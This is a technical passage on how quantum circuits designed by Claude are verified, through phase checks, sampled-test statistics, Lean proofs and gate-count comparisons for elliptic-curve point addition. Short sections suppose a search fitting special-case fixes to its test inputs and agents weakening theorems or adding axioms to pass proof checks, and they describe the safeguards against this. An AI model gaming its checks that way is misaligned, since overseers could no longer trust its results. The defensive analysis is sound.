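The phase check compares the final phase with the one the task requires. In ordinary arithmetic, the required phase is a plus sign on every input. For some tasks, the phase is the answer. For example, one of Google's competition problems requires a circuit that shifts the phase of each number $x$ by an amount that depends on $1/\sqrt{x}$.

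A strict phase check can also reject a harmless circuit. If the sign is negative on every input, the whole state is multiplied by −1, and no measurement can detect the change. Fu and Shang give the example of an ancilla that holds NAND (the opposite of AND) when the circuit clears it as if it held AND. The mistake reverses the sign for some measurement results, but it does so for every input. Rejecting such a circuit is usually safer, because a larger algorithm may run the component only when a control qubit is 1. The minus sign then applies to only some branches and is no longer harmless.

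### A phase error that the output bits hide

A three-qubit circuit can show a fault that only the phase check can find. Qubits $a$ and $b$ hold the input and the ancilla starts at 0. A Toffoli gate writes "$a$ AND $b$" to the ancilla, and a later step (left out here) uses it. HMR then clears the ancilla, and if the measurement result is 1, a CZ gate on $a$ and $b$ corrects the sign.

| Input $ab$ | Ancilla after the Toffoli | Sign if the result is 0 | Sign if the result is 1, without CZ | Sign if the result is 1, with CZ |
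|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0 | + | + | + |
| 01 | 0 | + | + | + |
| 10 | 0 | + | + | + |
| 11 | 1 | + | − | + |

If the designer forgets the CZ, the input bits are still unchanged and the ancilla still returns to 0 in every row, so both checks on the bits pass. The only trace of the mistake is the minus sign in the last row.

To see the damage, put $a$ and $b$ in an equal superposition of all four strings, run the circuit, and then apply a Hadamard gate to each of them. If the circuit is correct, the Hadamards undo the superposition and a measurement always gives 00. Without the CZ, a measurement result of 1 on the ancilla leaves the state

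$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|00\rangle + |01\rangle + |10\rangle - |11\rangle\big).$$

The Hadamards turn this into a state in which all four strings are equally likely, so 00 comes up only a quarter of the time. Since the ancilla gives 0 half the time, and does no harm when it does, the overall chance of 00 is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} \times 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{4} = \tfrac{5}{8}.$$

Now suppose the designer leaves out the clearing altogether. With the ancilla written last, the state before the Hadamards is

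$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big(|000\rangle + |010\rangle + |100\rangle + |111\rangle\big).$$

Three of the four terms have the ancilla at 0 and can interfere with each other. The fourth has it at 1, so it can't interfere with them. The first three terms contribute $9/16$ to the chance of measuring 00 on $a$ and $b$, and the fourth contributes $1/16$, so the total is again $5/8$.

The two faults give the same number because measuring the ancilla and ignoring the result has the same effect on $a$ and $b$ as leaving the ancilla entangled with them. Either way, information about whether both bits were 1 has gone somewhere that the rest of the computation does not use.

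Google's simulator uses this equivalence to handle the plain reset instruction, R, which is meant only for qubits that the circuit has already returned to 0. If a circuit resets a qubit that is still 1, the final bits look clean, so the simulator reverses the sign at random, which produces a phase error half the time.

Random testing would find the missing CZ quickly. The fault appears only when the input is 11, which is one random input in four, and the measurement result is 1, which happens half the time. That makes one test in eight, so the chance that a hundred tests all miss it is $(7/8)^{100}$, or less than two in a million. A fault that affects only very rare inputs is much harder to find this way.

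### Where the right answers come from

For each task, the public code has a reference function, an ordinary program that computes the right answer. Writing one is much easier than designing the circuit, because an ordinary program can branch, overwrite values and discard them.

Point addition shows how short such a function can be. To add two points $(x_1, y_1)$ and $(x_2, y_2)$ with different $x$ values, the program calculates

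$$\lambda = \frac{y_2 - y_1}{x_2 - x_1}, \qquad x_3 = \lambda^2 - x_1 - x_2, \qquad y_3 = \lambda(x_1 - x_3) - y_1,$$

in arithmetic that wraps around at a prime. The division is where modular inversion comes in. On the small curve $y^2 = x^3 + 7$ modulo 17, take the points (1, 5) and (3, 0). The slope $\lambda$ is −5 divided by 2. The inverse of 2 is 9, since 2 × 9 = 18 leaves a remainder of 1, so $\lambda$ is −45, which is equivalent to 6. The formulas then give the point (15, 13). The evaluator does the same with 256-bit numbers and compares the coordinates with the ones the circuit produced.

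The evaluator that Gu and colleagues call "independent" is independent of Claude's reasons for a design. It passes or fails a circuit only by how the circuit behaves, so a persuasive but wrong explanation doesn't help. It does depend on the task's definition, so if the reference function contained a mistake, the search would favour circuits that reproduced it.

One safeguard is to write the reference twice. Cesarone, Corradini and Scozzari (2026) did something similar in *Exact Quantum Search for Standard Quadratic Programming*, for circuits that test possible solutions to an optimization problem. They compared the integer formulas behind their circuits with a separate program that used exact fractions, and the two agreed on 660 problems. They then simulated 102 circuits on every basis state to check that the answers were right and the scratch qubits were clean.

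A circuit could also be fitted to the test inputs. To prevent this, the verifier in Google's competition computes a hash of the circuit file (a short fingerprint that changes completely if one byte of the file changes), combines it with a secret value and uses the result to generate the tests. Any edit to the circuit therefore changes the tests, and the secret value prevents competitors from trying small edits until they get an easy set.

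Checks of this kind have worked even when nobody had reason to trust the designers. Khattar and colleagues report that more than 100 people, most without a background in quantum computing, entered the ECDSA.Fail competition and used AI coding agents to cut the Toffoli count roughly in half. The organisers could accept entries from strangers because the test program checked each one in seconds.

### How the evaluator counts

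The evaluator can count a circuit's gates without running it on test inputs. Claude's program outputs a fixed list of gates, so the evaluator can go through the list, add up the Toffolis and track how many qubits are in use. The total is exact even when the circuit has been tested on only a sample of inputs. The average number of gates executed, which ECDSA.Fail uses, is different because it depends on the measurement results.

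The three-qubit example uses one Toffoli gate and three qubits, for a combined score of 3. Clearing the ancilla with a second Toffoli instead would raise the score to 6. The faulty version without the CZ also scores 3, because CZ is a Clifford gate and Clifford gates aren't counted.

Sometimes the faulty version would score better than the correct one. When the correction is a CCZ, as it is for the AND of three bits, omitting it would lower the count and leave every output bit correct. A search for low counts would tend to pick such designs, but the phase check rules them out.

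The tests also help check the qubit count. Reusing freed qubits lowers the peak, and Google's package does this automatically when a subroutine releases its scratch qubits. The saving is valid only if the freed qubit was at 0. If it still held a 1, the reset would reverse the sign at random and the circuit would fail some of its tests.

### Circuits that the method cannot check

Most complete quantum algorithms are outside the kickmix model. An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography puts qubits into superposition at the start and uses interference at the end to extract the answer. Both stages need Hadamard gates, so the evaluator can test the point addition in the middle but not run the whole attack. When a component in Google's competition has to work with parts outside the model, the organisers use formulas to calculate the resources those parts need and add them to the total.

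Some circuits outside the model, such as Clifford circuits, are easy to check by other means. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* (2026) describes a search similar to Claude's, in which a language model writes Python programs for Clifford circuits on physical qubits. Its verifier exhaustively checks whether each circuit meets a chosen standard of protection against faults. The evaluator for Claude's circuits does not consider this protection.

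The restriction matters most in chemistry. According to Fu and Shang, 44% to 72% of the Toffoli gates in each step of the leading method for calculating a molecule's lowest energy perform Givens rotations. A Givens rotation mixes two orbitals (states that an electron can occupy) by a chosen angle, so it turns one basis state into a superposition of two. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that their evaluator cannot handle these rotations. For their chemistry task, which used a cluster of two iron and two sulfur atoms, they optimized a different method that represents the molecule as a list of simpler terms.

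The evaluator's limits influenced which problem Claude worked on, and that was a significant concession. Fu and Shang compared the two methods on the same cluster and found that the one with Givens rotations needed almost 100 times fewer Toffoli gates in total. They attribute the difference to how each method represents the molecule, rather than to the quality of either circuit. The comparison is not exact, because the two methods also make different approximations, but a better circuit for a method that needs far more gates may have little practical use.

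Fu and Shang also found a way to check Givens rotations by following one string at a time. They split each rotation into three parts: a fixed set of Clifford gates that changes the basis, a core circuit that changes only phases, and the same Clifford gates in reverse. The change of basis can be proved correct once with ordinary algebra, so only the core needs testing.

The core applies the angle by means of a register of $b$ qubits in a special state,

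$$|G\rangle = \frac{|0\rangle + \zeta|1\rangle + \zeta^2|2\rangle + \cdots + \zeta^{N-1}|N-1\rangle}{\sqrt{N}}, \qquad N = 2^b, \quad \zeta = e^{-2\pi i/N}.$$

Adding a number $T$ to this register shifts every number in the superposition by $T$, wrapping around at $2^b$. Because the phases are evenly spaced, the result is the same state multiplied by $e^{2\pi i T/2^b}$. The addition therefore produces a rotation by an angle proportional to $T$, and a simulator can follow the addition string by string.

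A simple comparison of bits can reject a correct circuit. Multiplying the phase by $i$ has the same effect as adding a quarter of the register's range, so a circuit may leave the sum a quarter of the range short and make up for it with a factor of $i$. In Fu and Shang's most economical designs, the register's final value differs from the textbook sum on three-eighths of the inputs, and the phase always makes up the difference. Fu and Shang therefore check the value and phase together. For a 14-bit angle, the core circuit has 56 qubits, and their program checked all $2^{32}$ basis inputs in 49 seconds on five processor cores.

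They developed the design in conversation with an AI coding agent, without an automated search, and leave open whether their checker could guide such a search. Kohli (2026), in *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI*, describes a search that needs no test inputs. Language-model agents write quantum programs together with proofs of their correctness and resource use, and a computer then checks the proofs.

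## How much do sampled tests, permitted failures and proofs leave uncertain?

The linearity argument holds only if a circuit is right on every input. There are about $10^{154}$ ways to pick two points on a 256-bit elliptic curve, and the evaluator for point addition tests 100,000 of them. It also allows up to 20 failures, according to 林, who cites the published test program. A circuit that passes may therefore be wrong on some inputs. How much this matters depends on how common those inputs could be and on how the errors affect a superposition that contains them.

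### What 100,000 tests can establish

Suppose a circuit fails on a share $p$ of all inputs. If the evaluator draws $n$ inputs at random, the chance that none of them fails is

$$(1-p)^n \approx e^{-np}.$$

The chance that a circuit with true failure rate $p$ passes all $n$ tests falls to 5% when $np$ is about 3. After 100,000 tests without a failure, a true failure rate above 3 in 100,000 (0.003%) is hard to believe, because a circuit that bad would fail at least one test in over 95% of such runs. Statisticians call 0.003% a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

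The bound is looser when some tests fail. The number of failures in a test run roughly follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare events, with average $np$. If that average is 29.1, a run has 20 or fewer failures only 5% of the time. A circuit that passes with exactly 20 failures could therefore have a true failure rate of up to about 0.029%.

Neither calculation uses the number of possible inputs, so a random sample of 100,000 is as informative about $10^{154}$ inputs as about a billion.

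林 reports that only some tasks permit failures. Claude's circuit for the iron–sulfur cluster had a much larger test. Its input fills 72 qubits, and Fu and Shang report that Gu and colleagues ran it on every row of its lookup table and on $2^{24}$ (about 17 million) random inputs. Long and colleagues adapted the best circuit from the ECDSA.Fail competition for use in a full attack and found that it succeeded on 99.809% of 100,000 random inputs.

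| Circuit | Random tests | Failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude's point addition, if it only just passes | 100,000 | 20 | 0.029% |
| Claude's point addition, if no test fails | 100,000 | 0 | 0.003% |
| Claude's iron–sulfur circuit | 16,777,216 | 0 | 0.000018% |
| ECDSA.Fail point addition, adapted for a full attack | 100,000 | 191 | 0.22% |

Twenty failures is the pass mark for point addition, not the result of a particular circuit.

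### What a few bad inputs do to a superposition

Let $|\psi\rangle$ be the state that a perfect circuit would produce,

$$|\psi\rangle = \sum_x \alpha_x|x\rangle|f(x)\rangle|0\rangle,$$

and let $|\psi'\rangle$ be the state that the real circuit produces. Their overlap, $\langle\psi|\psi'\rangle$, is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they have nothing in common. Write $e$ for the total weight $|\alpha_x|^2$ of the inputs on which the circuit fails.

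The inputs that work contribute $1-e$ to the overlap. An input that ends with a wrong output or a dirty ancilla contributes nothing, because its final string differs from the right one. An input that ends with the right string and the wrong sign does more harm, since it contributes $-|\alpha_x|^2$. If every failure is of this kind, the overlap is

$$(1-e) - e = 1 - 2e.$$

An attack on elliptic-curve cryptography calls the point addition many times. Its Hadamard gates come before the first addition and after the last, so in between, each branch of the superposition passes through one definite string after another. A branch is spoiled if the circuit fails on it in any of the $k$ calls. If a share $e$ fails in each call, the spoiled branches have a total weight of at most $ke$, and the overlap is at least

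$$1 - 2ke.$$

For $e = 0.0002$, the pass mark, and $k = 28$ calls, this is $1 - 0.0112 = 0.9888$. If a perfect run of the algorithm gave the right answer every time, the real one would give it at least 97.8% of the time (the square of the overlap). The attack described earlier, which merges the additions 16 at a time, makes 32 calls, and the bound hardly changes:

| Share of inputs that fail | Lowest overlap after 28 calls | Lowest overlap after 32 calls |
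|---|---|---|
| 0.003% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| 0.02% | 0.989 | 0.987 |
| 0.029% | 0.984 | 0.981 |
| 0.191% (the adapted ECDSA.Fail circuit) | 0.893 | 0.878 |

Long and colleagues allow for failures by dividing a circuit's score by its success rate. This raises the score of their adapted circuit by only 0.2%, to 1.961 billion. But the adjustment covers only one call. Over 32 calls with independent failures, about 6% of the branches would fail in at least one call, so an attacker would need to allow for more repeats than the adjusted score implies.

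The permitted failures look harmless for Claude's point addition, because having to run the whole algorithm a few percent more often would barely slow an attacker.

### Inputs that do not resemble the samples

The evaluator measures a failure rate over its own random inputs, but $e$ is the weight of the failing inputs in the superposition that the algorithm feeds to the circuit. The calculation is weak here because the measured rate matches $e$ only if the algorithm's inputs resemble the evaluator's samples.

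When they do, random testing is better than it may seem, because a fault too rare for the tests to find also has too little weight to do much harm. The same number determines both the chance of finding the fault and the harm it can do.

The first call in an attack shows how the assumption can fail. The running total starts at one known point, and the circuit adds one of $2^{16}$ points from a table, so the call involves only 65,536 inputs. At a failure rate of 0.02%, about 13 of them would fail if they were typical, but many more could fail if they all shared a property that made errors more likely. It would be easy to check every one, since the evaluator already tests more inputs than that. Later calls involve far too many inputs to check individually, although starting the attack from a randomly chosen point would spread them over the curve.

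Exceptional cases need separate attention. The formula for adding two points divides by $x_2 - x_1$, so it fails when the two $x$ values are equal. This case will almost never arise in a random test or in a superposition spread over the whole curve, but it arises immediately in an algorithm that adds a point to itself.

### Errors that accumulate over many calls

The bound $1 - 2ke$ also assumes that branches stay separate between calls. Phase estimation, the standard method for calculating a molecule's lowest energy, violates this assumption. It repeats a "walk step" thousands of times, and part of each step mixes the basis states again before the next call. Branches that went wrong in one step can then interfere with those that go wrong in another.

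A weaker bound covers this case. The failing part of the state is a vector of length $\sqrt{e}$. At worst, the circuit replaces it with its opposite, which moves the state a distance of $2\sqrt{e}$. If the errors in $k$ calls all point the same way, the total distance is $2k\sqrt{e}$, and the overlap can fall to

$$1 - 2k^2e.$$

With 28 calls and $e = 0.0002$, the guarantee drops from 0.989 to 0.69.

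For the iron–sulfur circuit, the tests give no useful bound on the total distance. Fu and Shang use a stricter confidence level of 99%, which gives a failure rate of at most $2.7 \times 10^{-7}$ and a distance of at most about 0.00105 per call. They also calculate that phase estimation with this circuit needs 209,647 walk steps. Multiplying the distance per call by the number of steps gives an upper bound of about 220, which rules nothing out because two quantum states can never be more than 2 apart. To guarantee a total distance below 0.1, the failure rate $e$ would have to be below $6 \times 10^{-14}$, and showing that would take about 80 trillion tests without a failure.

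The 17 million successful tests cannot rule out a fault that matters over 200,000 steps, which is why Fu and Shang argue that a component of phase estimation needs exact verification. The circuit may still be right on every input, because an error bound too weak to guarantee anything is not evidence of a fault. It would also be a remarkable coincidence if any errors all reinforced one another over that many steps.

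### How designs use the allowance

A designer can treat permitted failures as one more resource to spend. Claude's circuits for modular inversion and decoding both do this.

The inversion circuit runs 533 rounds of divsteps. According to 林, the study's proof files give a worst case of 590 rounds, so any input that needs between 534 and 590 gets a wrong answer. The circuit has to contain the same rounds for every input, so leaving out 57 shortens every calculation by almost 10%. It also shortens the history of branches that the design has to store or recover. The resulting failures have to fit within an allowance of 20 in 100,000 inputs.

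*53 часа на задачу, над которой ученые бились годами*, a Russian news report (Antipov, 2026), describes how Claude reduced the number of qubits needed by a decoder for Reed–Solomon codes, a widely used family of error-correcting codes. The calculation can produce exceptional intermediate values that the circuit has to keep. Reserving room for the worst case would take hundreds of qubits. Claude ran 403 million simulations and found that the circuit almost always needs room for only one such value, so the design reserves 19 qubits for it. About one run in 10,000 needs more room and ends in an error, which the task permits.

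At a failure rate of one in 10,000, so many simulations would produce about 40,000 failures, enough to measure the rate to within about 1%. A test of 100,000 runs would produce around ten failures, and that result would be compatible with a true rate from about 5 to 18 in 100,000. Decoder errors don't accumulate if the algorithm calls the decoder only once. With $e = 0.0001$, the overlap after a single call is at least 0.9998.

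Long and colleagues point out that earlier point-addition designs, made without language models, also accept a small error rate in exchange for fewer gates or qubits.

### Could the search fit itself to its tests?

A search that tries many circuits might by chance accept one that fails somewhat more often than the rules allow, but not one that fails far more often. If the evaluator draws new inputs for each attempt, a circuit that fails on 0.029% of inputs passes one attempt in 20. At 0.04%, twice the limit, it passes about one attempt in 2,700, so a search through thousands of candidates might let one through. At 0.1%, it would pass less than once in $10^{21}$ attempts.

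Reusing the same 100,000 inputs would be riskier. The milder risk is tuning, where a designer could keep removing rounds from the inversion until exactly 20 of the known inputs failed. At worst, the test would then slightly understate the true failure rate, which would most likely be between about 0.012% and 0.03%.

A worse possibility is that the circuit contains special corrections for the inputs it has already failed on. They would not need many gates. Two points have four 256-bit coordinates, so recognising one particular pair takes an AND of 1,024 bits, or 1,023 Toffoli gates. Correcting 100 known failures would add roughly 100,000 gates to a circuit of four million, or about 2.5%. A search might accept that increase if the corrections allowed a bigger saving elsewhere, and the circuit would fail far more often on new inputs than on those already tested.

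Fresh inputs for the final grading would expose both problems. 林 gives the number of tests and the pass mark, but not whether the final grading used inputs that were not used during the search.

Outsiders can settle this without the team's help by running the public evaluator on the published circuits with a new random seed, and by reading the Python programs that generate the circuits, where a list of special cases would be easy to spot. Long and colleagues did a similar check on ECDSA.Fail. They reran a selection of the competition's past entries on 50,000 pseudorandom inputs each, and the success rates stayed close to one.

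The choice of test inputs can't change a circuit's gate count, but a poor set of tests can let an incorrect circuit with a low count pass.

### What the study's Lean proof covers

Part of the argument for the inversion circuit is proved in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Unlike a sampled test, a proof that passes this check establishes the result for every input the theorem covers.

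According to Antipov, Claude's first rules for recovering earlier branches from the remaining numbers worked only on small examples. Claude then turned to mathematical analysis, derived new algebraic relations and obtained a general formula. It tested the formula numerically before writing the proof in Lean.

According to 林, the proof files contain the mathematical results on recovering branches and the limit of 590 rounds. They also state that the proof does not cover the complete quantum circuit or its resource counts.

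The theorem therefore doesn't guarantee that the four million gates are correct. The recovery formula may be right while the circuit applies it wrongly, for instance because one register is a bit too short or one gate has the wrong control. The sampled tests would almost certainly catch such an error if it affected a noticeable share of inputs. They could miss one that appeared only when a chain of carries ran through an entire 256-bit number.

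The proof of the 590-round limit also doesn't justify stopping at 533. It guarantees that 590 rounds are enough, but the evidence on how many inputs need more than 533 comes from testing.

### Testing every input

Fu and Shang avoided sampling by choosing a component small enough to test completely. Their circuit performs a Givens rotation, the operation that the evaluator for Claude's circuits cannot handle. For an angle of $b$ bits, a complete test covers $2^{2b+4}$ basis states, so each extra bit quadruples the work. At 16 bits, the program checked all $2^{36}$ basis states (69 billion) in 14 minutes on five processor cores. At 17 bits, it checked $2^{38}$ in 62 minutes on seven cores. It found no errors at any width from 2 to 17.

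The test had to cover measurements as well as inputs. At 14 bits, the circuit makes 25 measurements, so each input has $2^{25}$ possible measurement records. At each measurement, Fu and Shang check that the ancilla still equals the AND of the two bits it came from, rather than drawing one record at random for each test. If the ancilla passes this check, the CZ correction described earlier makes both measurement results lead to the same state, so following a single record covers them all.

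Fu and Shang also tested the checker by adding four deliberate faults to the circuit. One omitted the CZ corrections, and another used an angle scale one bit too fine. The checker caught each fault on millions of basis states. All four were faults of phase or measurement, though, and none left a dirty ancilla or changed an input at the end. For widths of up to five bits, they also compared the circuit with a full simulation of the quantum state.

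Finally, they proved with ordinary algebra that the design is correct for every width. The complete tests check both that proof and the program that builds the circuit. For divsteps, the Lean proof doesn't cover that program, so sampled tests check it instead.

Checking every input is impractical for Claude's larger circuits. The iron–sulfur circuit has $2^{72}$ possible inputs, and checking them all would take about two million years at the speed of the 17-bit test, which used a much smaller circuit. The rotations are only one part of the published chemistry algorithm that Fu and Shang set out to improve. They took the figures for the other parts from existing formulas, without building or testing them.

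A complete test also depends on a correct description of the task. Fu and Shang had to interpret how finely the published algorithm divides the angles and which angle the stored number refers to. If either interpretation is wrong, the circuit gives the wrong rotation even though it passed on billions of basis states. A version one bit wider would then work, but it would save three Toffoli gates per rotation instead of five.

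For circuits made only of Clifford gates and measurements, one run can replace a complete set of tests. Each input qubit is first maximally entangled with a partner qubit, and the circuit then acts only on the input qubits. The final state, called the Choi state, contains the circuit's full effect on every possible input. *Agentic AI for Discovering Fault-Tolerant Quantum Circuits* uses the Choi state to specify targets for its search. An ordinary computer can track this state efficiently for Clifford circuits, but no efficient method is known for circuits with many Toffoli gates.

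### Proving the whole program

In November 2026, Google DeepMind took the proof-based approach much further. *Finding faster quantum algorithms with agents and formal verification* (Shirobokov, Jaderberg and Babbush, 2026) announced that teams of AI agents had designed quantum algorithms for modelling fusion energy, chemistry and enzymes. The paper behind the announcement, *Discovering formally verified quantum programs with AI* (Shirobokov, Kohli and colleagues), explains that the agents had to prove each program's correctness and resource cost in Lean.

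A researcher first writes a specification in Lean that states what the program must do and leaves blanks for the program, the number of ancillas, the claimed cost and the proofs. The agents fill in the blanks and use Lean's error messages to guide their next attempt.

The proofs use a system called quantum Hoare logic. Each statement has a precondition, a program and a postcondition, and asserts that if the precondition holds at the start, the postcondition holds at the end. The proof works backwards from the final postcondition. Suppose an ancilla must end at 0 and the last gate is a Toffoli that XORs "$a$ AND $b$" into it. The ancilla must then have held "$a$ AND $b$" just before that gate, which becomes the postcondition for the earlier gates. Repeating this step leads back to the start of the program, however many qubits or basis states are involved.

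A proof leaves less room for overfitting because there are no test inputs to fit. The agents could still cheat by editing their files to weaken a theorem, alter a definition or add an axiom. A separate program therefore compares each submission with a frozen copy of the specification and rejects it if any of these have changed. A person has to check the specification before the search begins, but doesn't have to check the resulting proof.

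One of the DeepMind problems allows a direct comparison of testing and proof. The task was to compute the arcsine of a 25-bit number with an error of at most $1.25 \times 10^{-7}$. As in Claude's search, the score was the number of qubits multiplied by the number of gates, but the gates counted were T gates instead of Toffolis.

| Stage | T gates | Qubits | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best published design | – | – | more than 108,000,000 |
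| Search with kickmix circuits, checked by testing | 4,152 | 100 | 415,200 |
| Further search with other gates, checked by proof | 3,698 | 100 | 369,800 |

Testing was enough for a 260-fold improvement. The agents then used gates outside the kickmix model to build a table look-up that needed a third fewer gates, which lowered the score by another 11%. Quick tests were therefore enough for most of the improvement on arithmetic that an ordinary computer can simulate. They suited this task particularly well because a 25-bit input has only 34 million possible values.

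Proof made a bigger difference where simulation was impossible. In the fusion problem, the program has to simulate an energetic helium nucleus moving among 218 electrons and 216 fixed protons. The agents' design uses 4,338 logical qubits and reduces combined resource use by a factor of 11.8. The specification requires an error of no more than 1% in the simulated evolution for every physically allowed electron state, which testing a sample of basis states could not establish.

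The fusion program's theorem covers only states that physics allows, in which no more than two electrons, with opposite spins, occupy the same point on the simulation's grid. The earlier design had to allow for every state that the qubits could represent, including those with too many electrons at one point, which never occur in nature. The new design needs fewer gates largely because it does not have to get those states right. Claude's inversion circuit likewise saves gates by giving wrong answers on inputs that should hardly ever matter. But while the theorem tells users of the fusion program exactly which states are excluded, the inversion circuit's failures are scattered among its valid inputs, and only their rate is known.

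The proof only partly establishes the factor of 11.8. Lean verified the new program's resource use, but the DeepMind team calculated the old program's resource use from the formula and parameters in an earlier paper.

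## How large are the gains, and compared with which designs?

A gain in a resource estimate is a ratio of two counts, so it depends on the older design as much as the new one. Anthropic says Claude's circuits beat the best published ones "in some cases by an order of magnitude or more". In two such cases, the most gate-heavy part of a decoder shrank about 12-fold, and a point addition used 17 times fewer Toffoli gates than an earlier circuit. The 17-fold figure is correct, but another published circuit for point addition uses fewer than half as many Toffoli gates as Claude's.

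### Seven of eight, or eight of eight

Anthropic mentions no exception among the eight tasks in its summary, so a reader would naturally take the claim to cover all of them. Gu and colleagues are more careful and claim only a better trade-off between gates and qubits for modular inversion.

Both descriptions can be true, because a design can improve on earlier work without beating it on both counts. The trade-off frontier, or Pareto frontier, is the set of circuits that no other circuit beats on both counts. With modular inversion, a new circuit joined the frontier without removing any of the circuits already there. The preprint's wording is the more reliable of the two.

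### A decoder with a fixed number of steps

Decoded quantum interferometry (DQI) is a quantum optimization algorithm that uses interference to make good solutions more likely. This requires decoding an error-correcting code in superposition. Khattar and colleagues discuss using DQI for optimal polynomial intersection, the problem of finding a low-degree polynomial that passes through as many permitted values as possible. For this problem, the code is a Reed–Solomon code.

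A Reed–Solomon decoder starts from a list of numbers called syndromes, which are all 0 if there are no errors. Otherwise, they follow a rule in which each number is a fixed combination of the ones before it. The rule encodes the positions of the errors, so the decoder's main task is to find the shortest rule that fits the list.

The earlier quantum circuit used the extended Euclidean algorithm, according to Antipov. This algorithm divides one polynomial by another, then divides the divisor by the remainder, and so on. The number and length of these divisions depend on the syndromes. One input may need four short divisions, while another needs one long and one short. A quantum circuit has to handle all of these sequences.

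Claude switched to the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, which reads the syndromes one at a time and corrects its rule after each. Suppose the syndromes are 2, 6, 4 and 5, in arithmetic that wraps around at 7:

| Syndrome | Rule so far | Prediction | Prediction off by | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | None | 0 | 2 | Multiply by 2 |
| 6 | Multiply by 2 | 4 | 2 | Multiply by 3 |
| 4 | Multiply by 3 | 18, or 4 after wrapping | 0 | No change |
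| 5 | Multiply by 3 | 12, or 5 after wrapping | 0 | No change |

In the second row, the algorithm divides the new discrepancy (2) by the earlier one (also 2) and adds the result to the multiplier. The final rule, "multiply by 3", corresponds to a single error at the position labelled 3.

Four syndromes take four rounds whatever their values, and every round has the same predict, compare and correct steps, so a circuit can repeat one block of gates a fixed number of times. Antipov reports that after some further changes, the part of the decoder that had used the most gates needed about 12 times fewer.

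Coding theorists have known the Berlekamp–Massey algorithm since the 1960s. Claude saw that it suited a reversible circuit better than the algorithm already in use, and worked out the details.

### Running divsteps backwards

The inversion circuit came from a similar switch. Euclid's algorithm is also the textbook way to find an inverse modulo a prime, and it has the same problem with divisions of varying length. Bernstein and Yang's divsteps replace them with uniform rounds on three numbers: a counter $\delta$, an odd number $f$ and a number $g$. Each round does one of the following:

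$$(\delta, f, g) \rightarrow \begin{cases} (1-\delta,\; g,\; (g-f)/2) & \text{if } \delta > 0 \text{ and } g \text{ is odd (swap)} \\ (1+\delta,\; f,\; (g+f)/2) & \text{if } \delta \le 0 \text{ and } g \text{ is odd (add)} \\ (1+\delta,\; f,\; g/2) & \text{if } g \text{ is even (halve)} \end{cases}$$

The calculation starts with $\delta = 1$, with the prime in $f$ and the number to invert in $g$. It ends when $g$ reaches 0. A second pair of numbers goes through matching steps and ends up holding the inverse, possibly with the wrong sign. For the inverse of 4 modulo 7, the main three numbers run as follows:

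| Round | Branch | $\delta$ | $f$ | $g$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | 1 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | Halve | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 2 | Halve | 3 | 7 | 1 |
| 3 | Swap | −2 | 1 | −3 |
| 4 | Add | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| 5 | Add | 0 | 1 | 0 |

A quantum circuit has to run these rounds in reverse to clean up, so at each row it must determine which branch led there. Sometimes the counter $\delta$ is enough to identify the branch. A swap always leaves $\delta$ at 0 or below, and an add leaves it at 1 or below. After rounds 1 and 2, $\delta$ is above 1, so both rounds must have been halvings, and the circuit needs no record of them.

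After round 3 the counter is −2, which any of the three branches could have produced. Undoing each branch gives three possible earlier states: (3, 7, 1) for a swap, (−3, 1, −7) for an add and (−3, 1, −6) for a halving. Two rounds that start from $\delta = 1$ can't bring the counter to −3, so only the swap is possible. The same check fails after round 4, where the candidates are (2, 3, 1), (−2, 1, −3) and (−2, 1, −2), because the counter can reach both 2 and −2 in three rounds. To identify the branch, the circuit needs some other relation between the numbers or a stored record of the branch.

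Claude looked for such relations in numbers hundreds of bits long. As 林 describes, the published design stores a note only when recovering it would take too many gates. If a circuit that divides one coordinate by another stored notes for all 533 rounds, along with the 256-bit numerator and 256-bit result, it would need 1,045 qubits before any workspace, compared with 935 for Claude's whole point addition.

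### Seventeen times fewer gates than which circuit?

Antipov reports that one version of the new architecture needs 12% more qubits than the most compact earlier circuit but 17 times fewer gates. The figures match a design in *Quantum Algorithm for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms with Space-Efficient Point Addition* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2026).

Luo and colleagues tried to use as few qubits as possible. They kept Euclid's algorithm and refined an older technique for sharing registers. As the algorithm runs, the remainders get shorter while another set of numbers gets longer, so both can occupy one register with a moving boundary between them. The boundary is in a different place in each branch of a superposition, so the circuit must find it before it can add or shift anything. Sharing the register this way saves qubits but takes a very large number of gates.

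For an $n$-bit prime, their point addition uses $3n + 6\lfloor\log_2 n\rfloor + 19$ logical qubits. At 256 bits that is

$$768 + 48 + 19 = 835.$$

The leading term of the Toffoli count is $1051n^2$, or about 68.9 million. Most of this comes from inversion, at $229n^2$ per run. The point addition contains a division and a multiplication, each of which runs the inversion circuit once forwards and once backwards, so the four runs account for $916n^2$. Against the counts for Claude's circuit, the two ratios are

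$$\frac{68.9\text{ million}}{4.01\text{ million}} \approx 17.2, \qquad \frac{935}{835} \approx 1.12.$$

Claude's circuit uses 17 times fewer gates than one whose designers accepted a very large gate count to save qubits.

In March 2026, Google published counts for two circuits but withheld the circuits themselves because they could help an attacker. It instead published a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of showing that a hidden circuit passes a test. Schrottenloher then published two explicit designs with slightly fewer Toffoli gates than Google's in *Optimized Point Addition Circuits for Elliptic Curve Discrete Logarithms* (2026).

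Luo and colleagues list the Toffoli totals of these four circuits for a whole attack. The count for one point addition is each total divided by 28, the approximate number of additions in an attack, minus about 197,000 gates for the table look-up. The last row below is the best ECDSA.Fail entry of late July.

| Point addition | Logical qubits | Toffoli gates (millions) | Product (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
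| Luo and colleagues | 835 | 68.9 | 57.5 |
| Claude | 935 | 4.01 | 3.7 |
| Google, fewer qubits | 1,175 | 2.69 | 3.2 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer qubits | 1,192 | 2.39 | 2.8 |
| Google, fewer gates | 1,425 | 2.10 | 3.0 |
| Schrottenloher, fewer gates | 1,446 | 1.86 | 2.7 |
| ECDSA.Fail | 1,151 | 1.30 (average executed) | 1.5 |

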